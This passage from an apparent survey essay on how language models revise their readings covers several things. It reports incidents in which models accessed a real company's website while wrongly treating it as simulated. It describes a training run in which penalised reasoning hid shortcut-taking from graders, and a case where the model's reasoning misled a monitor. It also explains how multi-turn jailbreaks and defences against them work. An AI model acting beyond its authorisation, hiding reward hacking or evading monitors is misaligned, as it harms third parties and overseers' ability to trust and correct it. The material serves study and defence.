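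But the research model did not write the decisive sentence itself. Anthropic's result shows that such a sentence would have been enough to stop it, and it rarely stopped in replays without one.

### The question a model doesn't ask

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and it correctly described the company's website as real in its reasoning. But it assumed the site was part of the exercise because it could reach it from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed key moments, only 1.5% of the replays contained reasoning that questioned who owned the site or whether the model had permission.

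The model could identify its lack of authorisation when questioned further. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always answered that its actions were not permitted. Statements about permission also affected its behaviour. In an unedited replay, it interacted with the site in some way about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, as one would expect if the model already treated the company as real. A notice on the site that access was forbidden reduced the figure to about 23%, and a direct note in the user's turn reduced it to zero.

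So Opus 4.7 could reach the right reading and would act on it, but its reasoning seldom included the question that leads to that reading. Mythos 5 failed differently, in that its reasoning did include the right question but mostly reached the wrong answer.

Reminders also become less effective within a few turns. Anthropic told Mythos 5 in a message that only the systems named in its task were allowed. When this message was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When one of the model's own turns followed the message, it stopped in 55%, and when three did, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It resembles the way a model's own earlier replies influence it in ordinary conversations.

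Newer models do better. When Anthropic showed them the transcripts of the incidents and asked whether the reasoning was biased, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 identified the bias nearly every time, while Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time on its own transcript. Anthropic notes that bias may be easier to see in another model's reasoning than in one's own. But the newer models also scored better in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, where they had to do the reasoning themselves. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5.

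### Taking back an answer

Taking back a wrong answer is a smaller act of reconsideration that researchers can study under more controlled conditions. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small open models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If the model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted in its second answer, so in principle it had the knowledge to correct them. Then they put the wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing.

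The models seldom took their answers back. The table shows how often they did so, in percent of wrong answers. The second set of questions asked for the child of a given parent, where the child is a celebrity:

| | Birthplace and profession | Children of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 13.2 | 1.5 |

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's internal state just after the answer. On the models' own answers, the probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but much better whether the model would take it back. They call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief, which can differ from what the model states when asked separately. This fits Tran's result that a truth probe can follow the answer a model sticks to.

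They then changed this state directly:

$$h'=h\pm\alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{right}}-\bar h_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $h$ is the state at the last token of the answer, $\bar h_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average states after right and wrong answers to the unrelated questions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of answers, and pushing towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero. The researchers edited only the state of that last answer token, so later tokens must have used the altered state for it to affect whether the model wrote a retraction.

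The 70% covers the whole dataset, including correct answers, so the push made the models doubt both correct and incorrect answers, without improving their judgement. Fine-tuning worked better because it brought the models' momentary beliefs closer to the facts.

Part of the effect came from keeping the model writing. Without the push towards "wrong", Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after its answer to 74% of the questions about birthplace and profession. With the push, it almost never stopped there and tended to add a detail such as the person's birthplace, which the model could then compare with the question. But continuing isn't enough, because Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped after its answer to these questions, even without a push, and still took back only 11.2% of its mistakes. The push also increased attention to the answer and changed the values that later tokens received from it.

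Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right". They note that such models also explore alternatives they don't need. We therefore can't count each "wait" as a revision. The passage in which Mythos 5 briefly took a website for a real one shows that a doubt can come up in the reasoning and disappear one step later without affecting the plan.

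### Can a model report what it meant?

If a model writes that it has changed its mind, the statement may come from its internal states or from what people usually write in that situation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal states and checking whether its reports about itself changed too.

One experiment examined how a model interprets its own earlier output. The researcher showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 normally apologised and called it an accident.

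Lindsey ran the same conversation again, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's states while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. To get this pattern, he recorded the model's state just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. With the pattern added, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had thought of bread. The text was the same in both runs, so the model's answer can't have depended on the text alone.

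Several controls support this. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern for a random other word did not have the same effect. Neither did the right pattern when Lindsey added it later, in the question about whether the model had meant the word. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the pattern hadn't simply overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest a little over halfway through the layers. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed it most clearly, and many of the other models showed it to a lesser degree.

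Lindsey concludes that the model decides whether it produced a word by consulting its earlier intentions, as recorded in the stored states. A simpler explanation is that the model could be judging whether the word fits, without consulting anything like an intention. After the change, the states of the sentence contain something about bread, so "bread" may seem a more natural response to it. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model may be able to repeat a sentence whose stored meaning has shifted.

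In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might plant a thought in its states and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to notice one. Planting the same concepts didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

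The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the planted concept.

Some of the failures look like reconsideration. When Lindsey added the pattern for "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as introspection, because the model probably worked it out from the strange word it had just written, as any reader could have done.

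The experiments show that a model's statements about itself sometimes depend on its internal states. However, Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and the experiments cover Claude models up to Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced. The invented reasons for "bread" also show that a model's report can depend on a real internal state and still give a false account of how that state arose.

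### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Reasoning can be useful without being faithful. For instance, it helped models deal with withdrawn evidence, but the reasons they wrote down may not have been the ones that led to their answers.

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's report. During this small run, words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share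 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 11 shortcuts the model didn't mention at the start, there were about 46 at the end. Most shortcuts still left some trace in the reasoning, so it was still somewhat informative. But anyone who judged the model only by what it wrote would have thought it was cheating less. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The company says this is why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

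The run is about shortcuts, not reading prompts, but the same thing could happen to reflective reasoning. A model that got worse grades for writing "this looks like a test" might stop writing it and still behave differently when it is being tested. It would fail the first of the three tests and pass the second, and a researcher who searched its reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness would find none.

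Mythos 5's stated confidence was open to doubt even without any penalty on its reasoning. When Anthropic presented a question about possible harm as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of the model's answers that acknowledged such harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After the follow-up question, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In the text, the model reconsiders its answer, but it had learned nothing new about the target. The user had only pointed out that the answer was hard to reconcile with its plan.

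Anthropic also used a tool that describes internal states in ordinary language. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of these, the tool described the model's internal states as being about something real. This might mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

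Written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. Anthropic ran an AI monitor over the transcripts to see whether it would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it read repeated statements that everything was simulated and concluded that no one was being harmed. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, seeing the reasoning helped. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had eventually written that it was harming a real company, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone.

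## Do models recognise a harmful request that is spread over several messages?

A model that misses the purpose of an ordinary conversation gives a poor answer, such as recommending an airport hotel to someone who needs to be at the university. If the user is hiding a harmful purpose, the same failure can lead it to give dangerous help. A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over several messages so that no single message reveals the aim. To notice the attack, a model has to use the later messages to work out what the earlier ones were for.

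### Why single messages aren't enough

Suppose that for every 1,000 users without a harmful aim there is one who has it, and that a certain message is four times as likely to come from the user with the aim. Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ messages:

$$\frac{P(H\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(\bar H\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_i\mid H)}{P(m_i\mid\bar H)}$$

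$H$ means that the user has the harmful aim, $\bar H$ means that the user doesn't, and $m_i$ is the $i$-th message. After one message, the odds are 4 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.4%. A model that refused at this point would turn away 250 innocent users for every harmful one. After five such messages, the ratios multiply to $4^5=1{,}024$, so the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, a probability of about 51%.

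The five messages are equally suspicious, so a filter that checks each one separately never gets beyond 0.4%. Averaging the five results doesn't help either, since the average of five equal ratios is the same as any one of them. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) makes a similar point about existing defences, citing an analysis that found averaged risk scores insufficient because of how they are calculated.

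The formula assumes that the messages are independent once we know whether the user has the aim. Real messages seldom are, because someone who has asked one question about a subject is likely to ask another, whatever their reason. Suppose the first message still has a ratio of 4, but each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.5 given the messages before it. The combined ratio is then about 20 rather than 1,024, and the probability is 2% rather than 51%. A system that multiplied the separate ratios would far overestimate the probability that students, professionals and curious people have the aim, when they ask questions like an attacker's for innocent reasons.

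Dependence can also make the messages more revealing together than apart. Each message might be equally common among harmful and innocent users, while the combination is 1,000 times as common among harmful ones. Each message's ratio would then be 1, but the probability that the user is harmful would be 50% after the last message. To detect this, a system has to consider how the messages fit together. This is the closest detection comes to reinterpretation, because the last message changes what the first one is evidence of.

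Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that some harmful aims become visible only across several conversations, so a monitor that sees only one conversation can't detect them.

### What earlier turns do to a later reply

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how a conversation affects the internal states of two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One is the ordinary model, and the other has extra safety training, known as circuit breakers, that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content.

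For each model, they trained a probe to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, using 2,400 of each. All of these replies answered single messages. On held-out data, the probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate. (The researchers seem to have divided the data by token rather than by reply. If so, parts of one reply could be in both the training and the test data, which would make the probes look better than they are.)

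They then took five conversations in which an attack had succeeded and kept the final reply the same. They gave the model this reply with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. With more history in context, the probes tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the probes classified many more tokens as harmful.

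The effect hardly depended on whether the earlier replies were labelled as the model's own. The results were nearly identical when the researchers put the whole history into one user message. They also hid the earlier replies from the final one. In some conversations this raised the probes' harmfulness scores for the final reply, but in others it changed little, so the user's messages probably had most of the influence there.

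As in Gemma's long conversations, earlier text influenced what came later, and the later reply did not lead the models to reinterpret the earlier text. If anything, the harmless impression from the early turns carried over to the reply. But the experiment didn't measure how the models read the early messages by the end. Researchers could test this by asking the model, after the last message, what the first one was for, and comparing its answer with the one it gives when the conversation ends innocently.

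The evidence also comes from only five conversations and two models that are small and now old. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it is hard to know how far the probes measure the models' own notion of harm rather than some other difference between single messages and conversations. Any long history might shift the models' states away from those the probes were trained on, much as a long conversation disrupted the truth probes in Gemma. Putting an unrelated, harmless conversation of the same length before the same reply would show how much of the effect a long history alone produces.

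The study also doesn't show that the shift causes a model to comply. All five attacks had succeeded, so there were no failed ones to compare them with, and the researchers didn't edit the states to see whether the model would then refuse.

### Accumulated context or extra attempts?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks work because no single request is openly harmful, so the model's states stay in a region associated with harmless content. By the last turn the model has all the context it needs for a harmful reply, but it still represents that reply as harmless.

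Another view is that attackers benefit mainly from having more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that when one attack method succeeds more often than another, it may have had a larger search budget. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success, even if the model retains no information between them.

Comparisons between multi-turn and single-message attacks often don't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra attempts. In automated tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, 54.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against the model with circuit breakers, while earlier research had found an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks. But the multi-turn attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and try again up to ten times, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the conversation.

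Some results from research on defences fit the rival view. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with repeated single messages, each in a fresh conversation. The attacker obtained harmful help for 67.5% of the test goals within three attempts and for 90.8% within ten. Seven multi-turn methods averaged 74.9% against the same model. The methods didn't all have the same budget, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that an attacker can obtain harmful help from this model for most of the test goals without any accumulated context.

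Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, let an attacker adapt to a defended model over one, three or five rounds. The attacker succeeded for 26% of the goals with one round and just under 68% with five. Five independent rounds, each with a 26% chance of success, would have a 78% chance of at least one success, so the extra rounds are enough to explain the rise.

The best evidence against the rival view comes from Li and colleagues, who varied these factors separately. They found that success depended more on how the attacker organised the aim across the conversation than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. This also counts against the simplest version of the context explanation, that any long conversation would work. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) report in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that about half of the earlier messages often turned out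 to be unnecessary in hindsight, although the attacker may have needed them to find the later ones.

Extra attempts help an attacker find messages that work, and the conversation history affects how the model processes those messages. The shift in the probe experiment can't be due to extra attempts, because the reply was fixed. How much each factor adds to the success of real attacks is still unclear.

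### Monitors that read the whole exchange

A developer can leave the model unchanged and have a second system monitor the conversation. One reason to do so is that models identify harmful content better when evaluating text than when writing it, according to research that *THRD* (2026) cites.

Shen and colleagues built such a monitor, TurnGate, from a small model with 4 billion parameters. It reads the conversation together with the reply that the main model has drafted, and either passes the reply on or blocks it. The draft matters because the same questions can lead to a safe conversation if the replies stay general and to a dangerous one if they go into detail. TurnGate therefore tries to find the first turn at which the user would have enough information to cause harm:

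$$t^*=\min\{t: S(x_t,g)=1\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the draft, and $g$ is the harmful aim. $S$ is 1 if $x_t$ contains enough information to achieve that aim and 0 otherwise. A block is premature before $t^*$ and too late after it.

The researchers generated 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones in two technical fields. The harmless ones used much of the same vocabulary, so a monitor couldn't succeed by reacting to technical terms. The table shows the results on conversations that the researchers had held back, in percent:

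| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmless: wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 78.8 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2, whole exchange | 78.7 | 7.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 41.2 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Small model trained on labels for whole conversations | 8.9 | 62.9 | 39.1 |
| TurnGate | 17.7 | 40.9 | 16.6 |

The two guard models at the top are general-purpose safety filters. They received the full history and the draft reply but still missed most of the harmful conversations, so a monitor given the whole exchange won't necessarily use it.

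TurnGate does much better, but it blocked only 41.4% of the harmful conversations at exactly the right turn. Blocking early does no damage when the user has a harmful aim, but it suggests that the monitor often reacts to signs of danger before the information is sufficient, and innocent conversations can show the same signs. Some of what TurnGate learned also applies only to the field it was trained on. When it was trained on one field and tested on the other, it missed 50.3% and 41.2% of harmful conversations, compared with 20.8% and 11.8% when it was trained on the field it was tested on.

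Seeing the earlier turns can even make a monitor worse. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without them, setting it each time to stop 5% of harmless conversations. With the earlier turns included, more attacks succeeded on five of six datasets, and on one of those five the success rate rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. This is consistent with harmless early turns making a later reply look harmless, as in the experiment with Llama. But the guard has only about a billion parameters, and it may just be bad at handling long inputs.

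Their own system, Conf-Guard, gives each turn a safety score and ends the conversation when the score falls below a threshold. Its distinctive feature is a statistical guarantee about that threshold:

$$P(\tau\le\tau^*)\ge\gamma$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the last turn the user sees, $\tau^*$ is the last safe one, and $\gamma$ is the share of attacks the developer wants to stop in time. To set the threshold, the developer needs a collection of known attacks. With 60 of them and a target of 90%, the method chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least 55 in time. The guarantee holds if new attacks come from the same source as the known ones. When the researchers tested the system on kinds of attack that were missing from the collection, it still met the target in most cases but not all.

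A system could satisfy the guarantee by ending every conversation immediately, so the number of false alarms matters just as much. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 19.8% and 47.2% of attacks still succeeded on the two datasets written by people, compared with between 3.4% and 12.5% on the datasets written by an AI. Tests that use only automated attackers may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

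*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first condenses each turn and then analyses how the turns relate. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct. Its false-alarm rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems the researchers tested. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company that may have a commercial interest in the result.

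### Weighing two readings before each reply

Miah and colleagues trained the model itself to reconsider the conversation. Before each reply, the model writes the case for a harmless reading of the conversation so far and the case for a harmful one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The risk score determines, by a fixed rule, whether the model answers normally, answers within limits or declines.

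This training reduced the average success rate of the seven multi-turn attack methods against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 74.9% to 14.5%. Two of the methods were not used in the training, and their success rates fell to about 20%. The trained model complied fully with 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts, about as many as before. An earlier defence that also uses written reasoning let 31.4% of attacks through and complied with only 53.1% of the harmless prompts.

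However, the harmless prompts in that test were single messages, so the 93.3% figure doesn't measure how often the model would refuse an innocent user after a long conversation about a sensitive subject, which is the harder case.

During attacks, the model noted at least one warning sign in 4% of conversations at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh. It almost never did so in harmless conversations. The later messages may have led it to read the earlier ones differently, or they may have been more suspicious in themselves. Giving the model only the later messages would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it declined just as often, it wouldn't have needed to reinterpret anything.

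The written readings look like reflective reasoning about the prompt, and the model's actions match them closely. But training rewarded that match, so it is weak evidence that weighing the two readings improves the decisions. A stronger test would swap the two plausibility scores partway through the reasoning and check whether the model's action changed.

### Protection without recognition

A defence can also work without recognising the attack. Many automated attackers rely on a second AI that scores how close each reply comes to the harmful goal. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) disrupts this feedback by rewording the model's replies so that they keep their meaning but receive misleading scores. Across five multi-turn attack methods, this lowered the average success rate against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best ordinary guard model lowered it only to 40.4%.

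D-Judge doesn't block anyone, so it has no false-alarm rate. Its cost is in the quality of the replies, because it rewords them for innocent users too. On a general test of conversation, the average score of the underlying model fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though its ability to follow precise instructions hardly changed. (An AI graded the conversation test, and D-Judge's training teaches it to influence AI graders, so the true loss may be smaller.)

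D-Judge's success also bears on the dispute about attempts. The reworded replies leave the content of the conversation much the same, yet the attacks mostly fail once the attacker can't tell which attempts are getting closer. These automated methods therefore seem to depend heavily on searching for messages that work. Part of the effect comes from attackers stopping too soon because a misleading score makes them think they have succeeded. Against the most resistant attack method, D-Judge reduced the success rate from 73.0% to 17.0%, but only to 30.8% if the attacker kept going after a top score. The defence was also weaker when the attacker used a newer model for scoring, and Gong and colleagues don't expect it to stop attackers who prepare their messages on a different system.

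### False alarms and laboratory safeguards

Most users are innocent, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most of the conversations a monitor stops are harmless. With a million harmless conversations and 1,000 harmful ones, the same odds as in the example at the start, the monitor would stop 50,000 harmless conversations. Even if it also caught every harmful one, only about 2% of the conversations it stopped would be harmful. TurnGate's 16.6% is not directly comparable because it is the rate for harmless conversations that closely resemble harmful ones, and most ordinary conversations don't.

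AI companies therefore have to keep false alarms very rare or make them less disruptive. Anthropic has tried both. When a safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model instead of refusing. Many everyday questions about health and education also triggered the switch, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update made such switches about 85% less frequent in testing.

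*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a broader safeguard from the same company. An earlier version checked the user's input and the model's output separately, and the newer one checks them together. It first uses a probe on the model's internal states, then combines the probe with a separate classifier for a second check. Anthropic compared four versions by how often human attackers found serious weaknesses and by how many requests each refused in its first week of real use. The newest version resisted attacks best, and the company considered its refusal rate acceptable. If a probe can misclassify a harmful reply as harmless after a long conversation, as the results from Llama suggest, it makes sense to pair it with a classifier that reads the text.

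Anthropic also tests its models' own responses, with and without these outer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. The two abilities can evidently change separately, so good results on single messages can't replace tests of whole conversations. Anthropic reports that placing safety instructions before the conversation helped Claude Opus 5 in both kinds of test.

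Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to the behaviour in question. Anthropic says it tends to raise concerns about a request's direction earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This is useful, but a model could do it by being more suspicious of first messages, without later reinterpreting them.

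## Does revising a reading show understanding or pattern-matching?

Suppose a model reads both messages about Anna and interprets them correctly. It places her in hospital on Thursday night, takes the people on the third floor to be patients and nurses, and suggests something that suits a person on crutches. Some researchers would say that it understood the messages, and others that it matched patterns in text very well. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

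### What each side expects

People who deny that models understand make different claims. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese texts, which he can't read, and an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. To the people outside, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. He is running a program but understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

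Searle was writing about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a reader should say no. We could add a later scene in which a director shouts "cut" and asks for another burnt hamburger, which would mean the man was an actor and was never angry. A good enough rulebook would cover this too, and Searle could follow it to hand out the right symbols without knowing that the story had changed. His argument therefore predicts no failures of revision, even in unfamiliar cases, so we can't test it by checking whether a model revises correctly.

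A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man inside doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still understand no Chinese. His answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand Chinese unless the person does, which defenders of the reply deny. Searle accepts that machines can think, and counts people among those that do, but he thinks a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, which no program provides by itself.

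Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. They use a thought experiment to make a claim that behaviour can test. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she faces a bear, has only a few sticks, and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

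Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language will eventually make errors that reveal its lack of understanding, because people keep saying new things. This implies that such a system should revise its reading correctly after twists that are common in its training text, such as a discharge from hospital, but fail when the twist is new.

Bender and Koller tried the request about the bear on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice on such questions, so the example is no longer persuasive. The argument is harder to refute, because it covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from program code that comes with tests of what it should do. Today's assistants also learn from people's ratings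 and from tasks with checkable answers, and many learn from images, so the argument, taken literally, no longer applies to them.

On the other side, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a grasp of connections and look for it inside the models. They distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a component that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers turned it up far enough, the model said that it was the bridge.
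- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects facts through a rule. Researchers trained a tiny transformer on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, and the researchers found that it was now adding the numbers as rotations of a circle.

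On this account, a model should revise its reading correctly in unfamiliar cases whenever mechanisms like these produce its answer. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that these mechanisms always produce it.

### The argument from architecture

The causal mask suggests a short argument that models can't understand:

1. To understand a text, a reader has to revise its parts in light of the whole.
2. A model with a causal mask never changes the states it has computed for earlier parts.
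3. So a model with a causal mask doesn't understand texts.

The first premise is an old idea from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which holds that we understand the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. *Remember Wegener* (Nerlich, 2026) describes how language models have revived interest in this tradition under the name "computational hermeneutics", and recommends going back to Philipp Wegener's theory of situated meaning as well as to the better-known Wilhelm Dilthey and Hans-Georg Gadamer.

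The first premise requires a change in how the reader interprets the part, while the second, though true, is about the stored record of it. Connecting them requires a further premise, that revision must happen in the original states, which is hard to defend. A detective who takes notes in ink can realise on page 40 what an entry on page 3 meant, and use that entry differently from then on without altering it. A model can similarly use the fixed states of earlier tokens differently when it processes later ones.

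The added premise also has strange consequences. BERT would meet the condition because it recomputes the state of every word as a sentence grows, and GPT-5 wouldn't, but few people would conclude that BERT is the better candidate for understanding. A model with a causal mask could come closer to meeting the condition if the user pasted the message in twice, because the second copy's states can reflect how the message ends.

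Human readers might not pass either. Nobody knows whether people overwrite their first reading in memory, and the study of *The Sixth Sense* couldn't determine this. If understanding requires the old reading to lose its influence, people often fail, because misreadings of garden-path sentences affect their answers even when they have worked out the rest of the sentence. We don't usually conclude that these readers don't understand English. It's more reasonable to assume that someone who understands a text can usually revise their reading of its parts when necessary. The attention mask doesn't settle whether models can do that, so we need experiments to find out.

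A defender of the argument could instead appeal to the number of layers. If each revision depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many a model can make before it has to write something down. This limit is real and predicts particular failures, but it can't by itself rule out understanding, since most people couldn't follow 200 swaps in a warehouse without paper.

### A theory of meaning taken from transformers

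In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) asks what theory of word meaning the transformer architecture would embody if transformers do interpret text.

Philosophers disagree about how much of what we say comes from the words and how much from the situation. Suppose someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true when said to a photographer who needs something green for a picture, and false when said to a botanist who is trying to identify the plant. Contextualists think situations adjust the meanings of words like this throughout language. They call the adjustment modulation when the word itself doesn't require it, unlike with "I" and "here", which require a speaker and a place. Semantic minimalists reply that sentences also have a literal meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next.

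Grindrod finds that tokens in a transformer have a standing meaning, but that context almost always modifies it. Each token starts with a list of numbers that is the same in every text, and he treats this list as the token's standing meaning. Attention then adjusts the list in each layer, with no built-in restriction on which parts of the context it uses or what it changes.

To support the claim that these starting lists carry meaning, Grindrod looks at which words have similar lists in BERT. The closest to "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". For "rock", they include "stone" and "cliff" but also "pop" and "punk", so the two senses of "rock" share one starting list. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive, since theories of meaning usually give a word with unrelated senses a separate entry for each.

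The theory assumes that models interpret sentences and that the adjusted states are their interpretations. Grindrod says this assumption is controversial and doesn't try to prove it, so his theory can't serve as evidence that models understand. He suggests that readers who reject the assumption can still treat a transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation worked in a similar way, showing how people's preferences about neighbours could divide a city, though it didn't describe any real one. The transformer would then show one way interpretation could work, a more limited claim that Bender and Koller could accept.

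Grindrod describes words as adjusting to the words around them, but he doesn't discuss the difficulty that the causal mask creates for this description. He sets aside the difference between bidirectional and left-to-right models, and he takes his examples of similar words from BERT, which is bidirectional and fits the description well. In a model with a causal mask, a word can adjust only to the words before it. Grindrod points out that the states for "Birds fly" change when "London is the capital of England" comes before it. If the sentence about London came after it instead, those states would stay the same. Context never changes the states of a text's first token, because nothing comes before it.

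If the model's interpretation of "leaving" is the adjusted state of that word, then the surgeon's message comes too late to change that state, and the model has permanently misinterpreted the word. But the model may still answer every question about Anna correctly. To explain that, the theory would have to place part of the interpretation in the states of later tokens, and then no single list of numbers would be the meaning of "leaving" in its context.

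With that change, the fallback also helps counter the argument from architecture, because even a mere model of an interpreter can show that a system can reach a revised reading without rewriting anything.

### The argument from behaviour

The case for understanding usually starts from what models can do:

1. Models revise correctly in cases that are new to them.
2. Stored surface patterns could not produce these revisions.
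3. So the models understand what they are revising.

The first premise holds better for some models than for others. Strong models follow explicit updates and withdrawals almost without error, while many smaller ones abandon conclusions that still have good support. It is also hard to know whether a case is new to a model, because the training text is so large.

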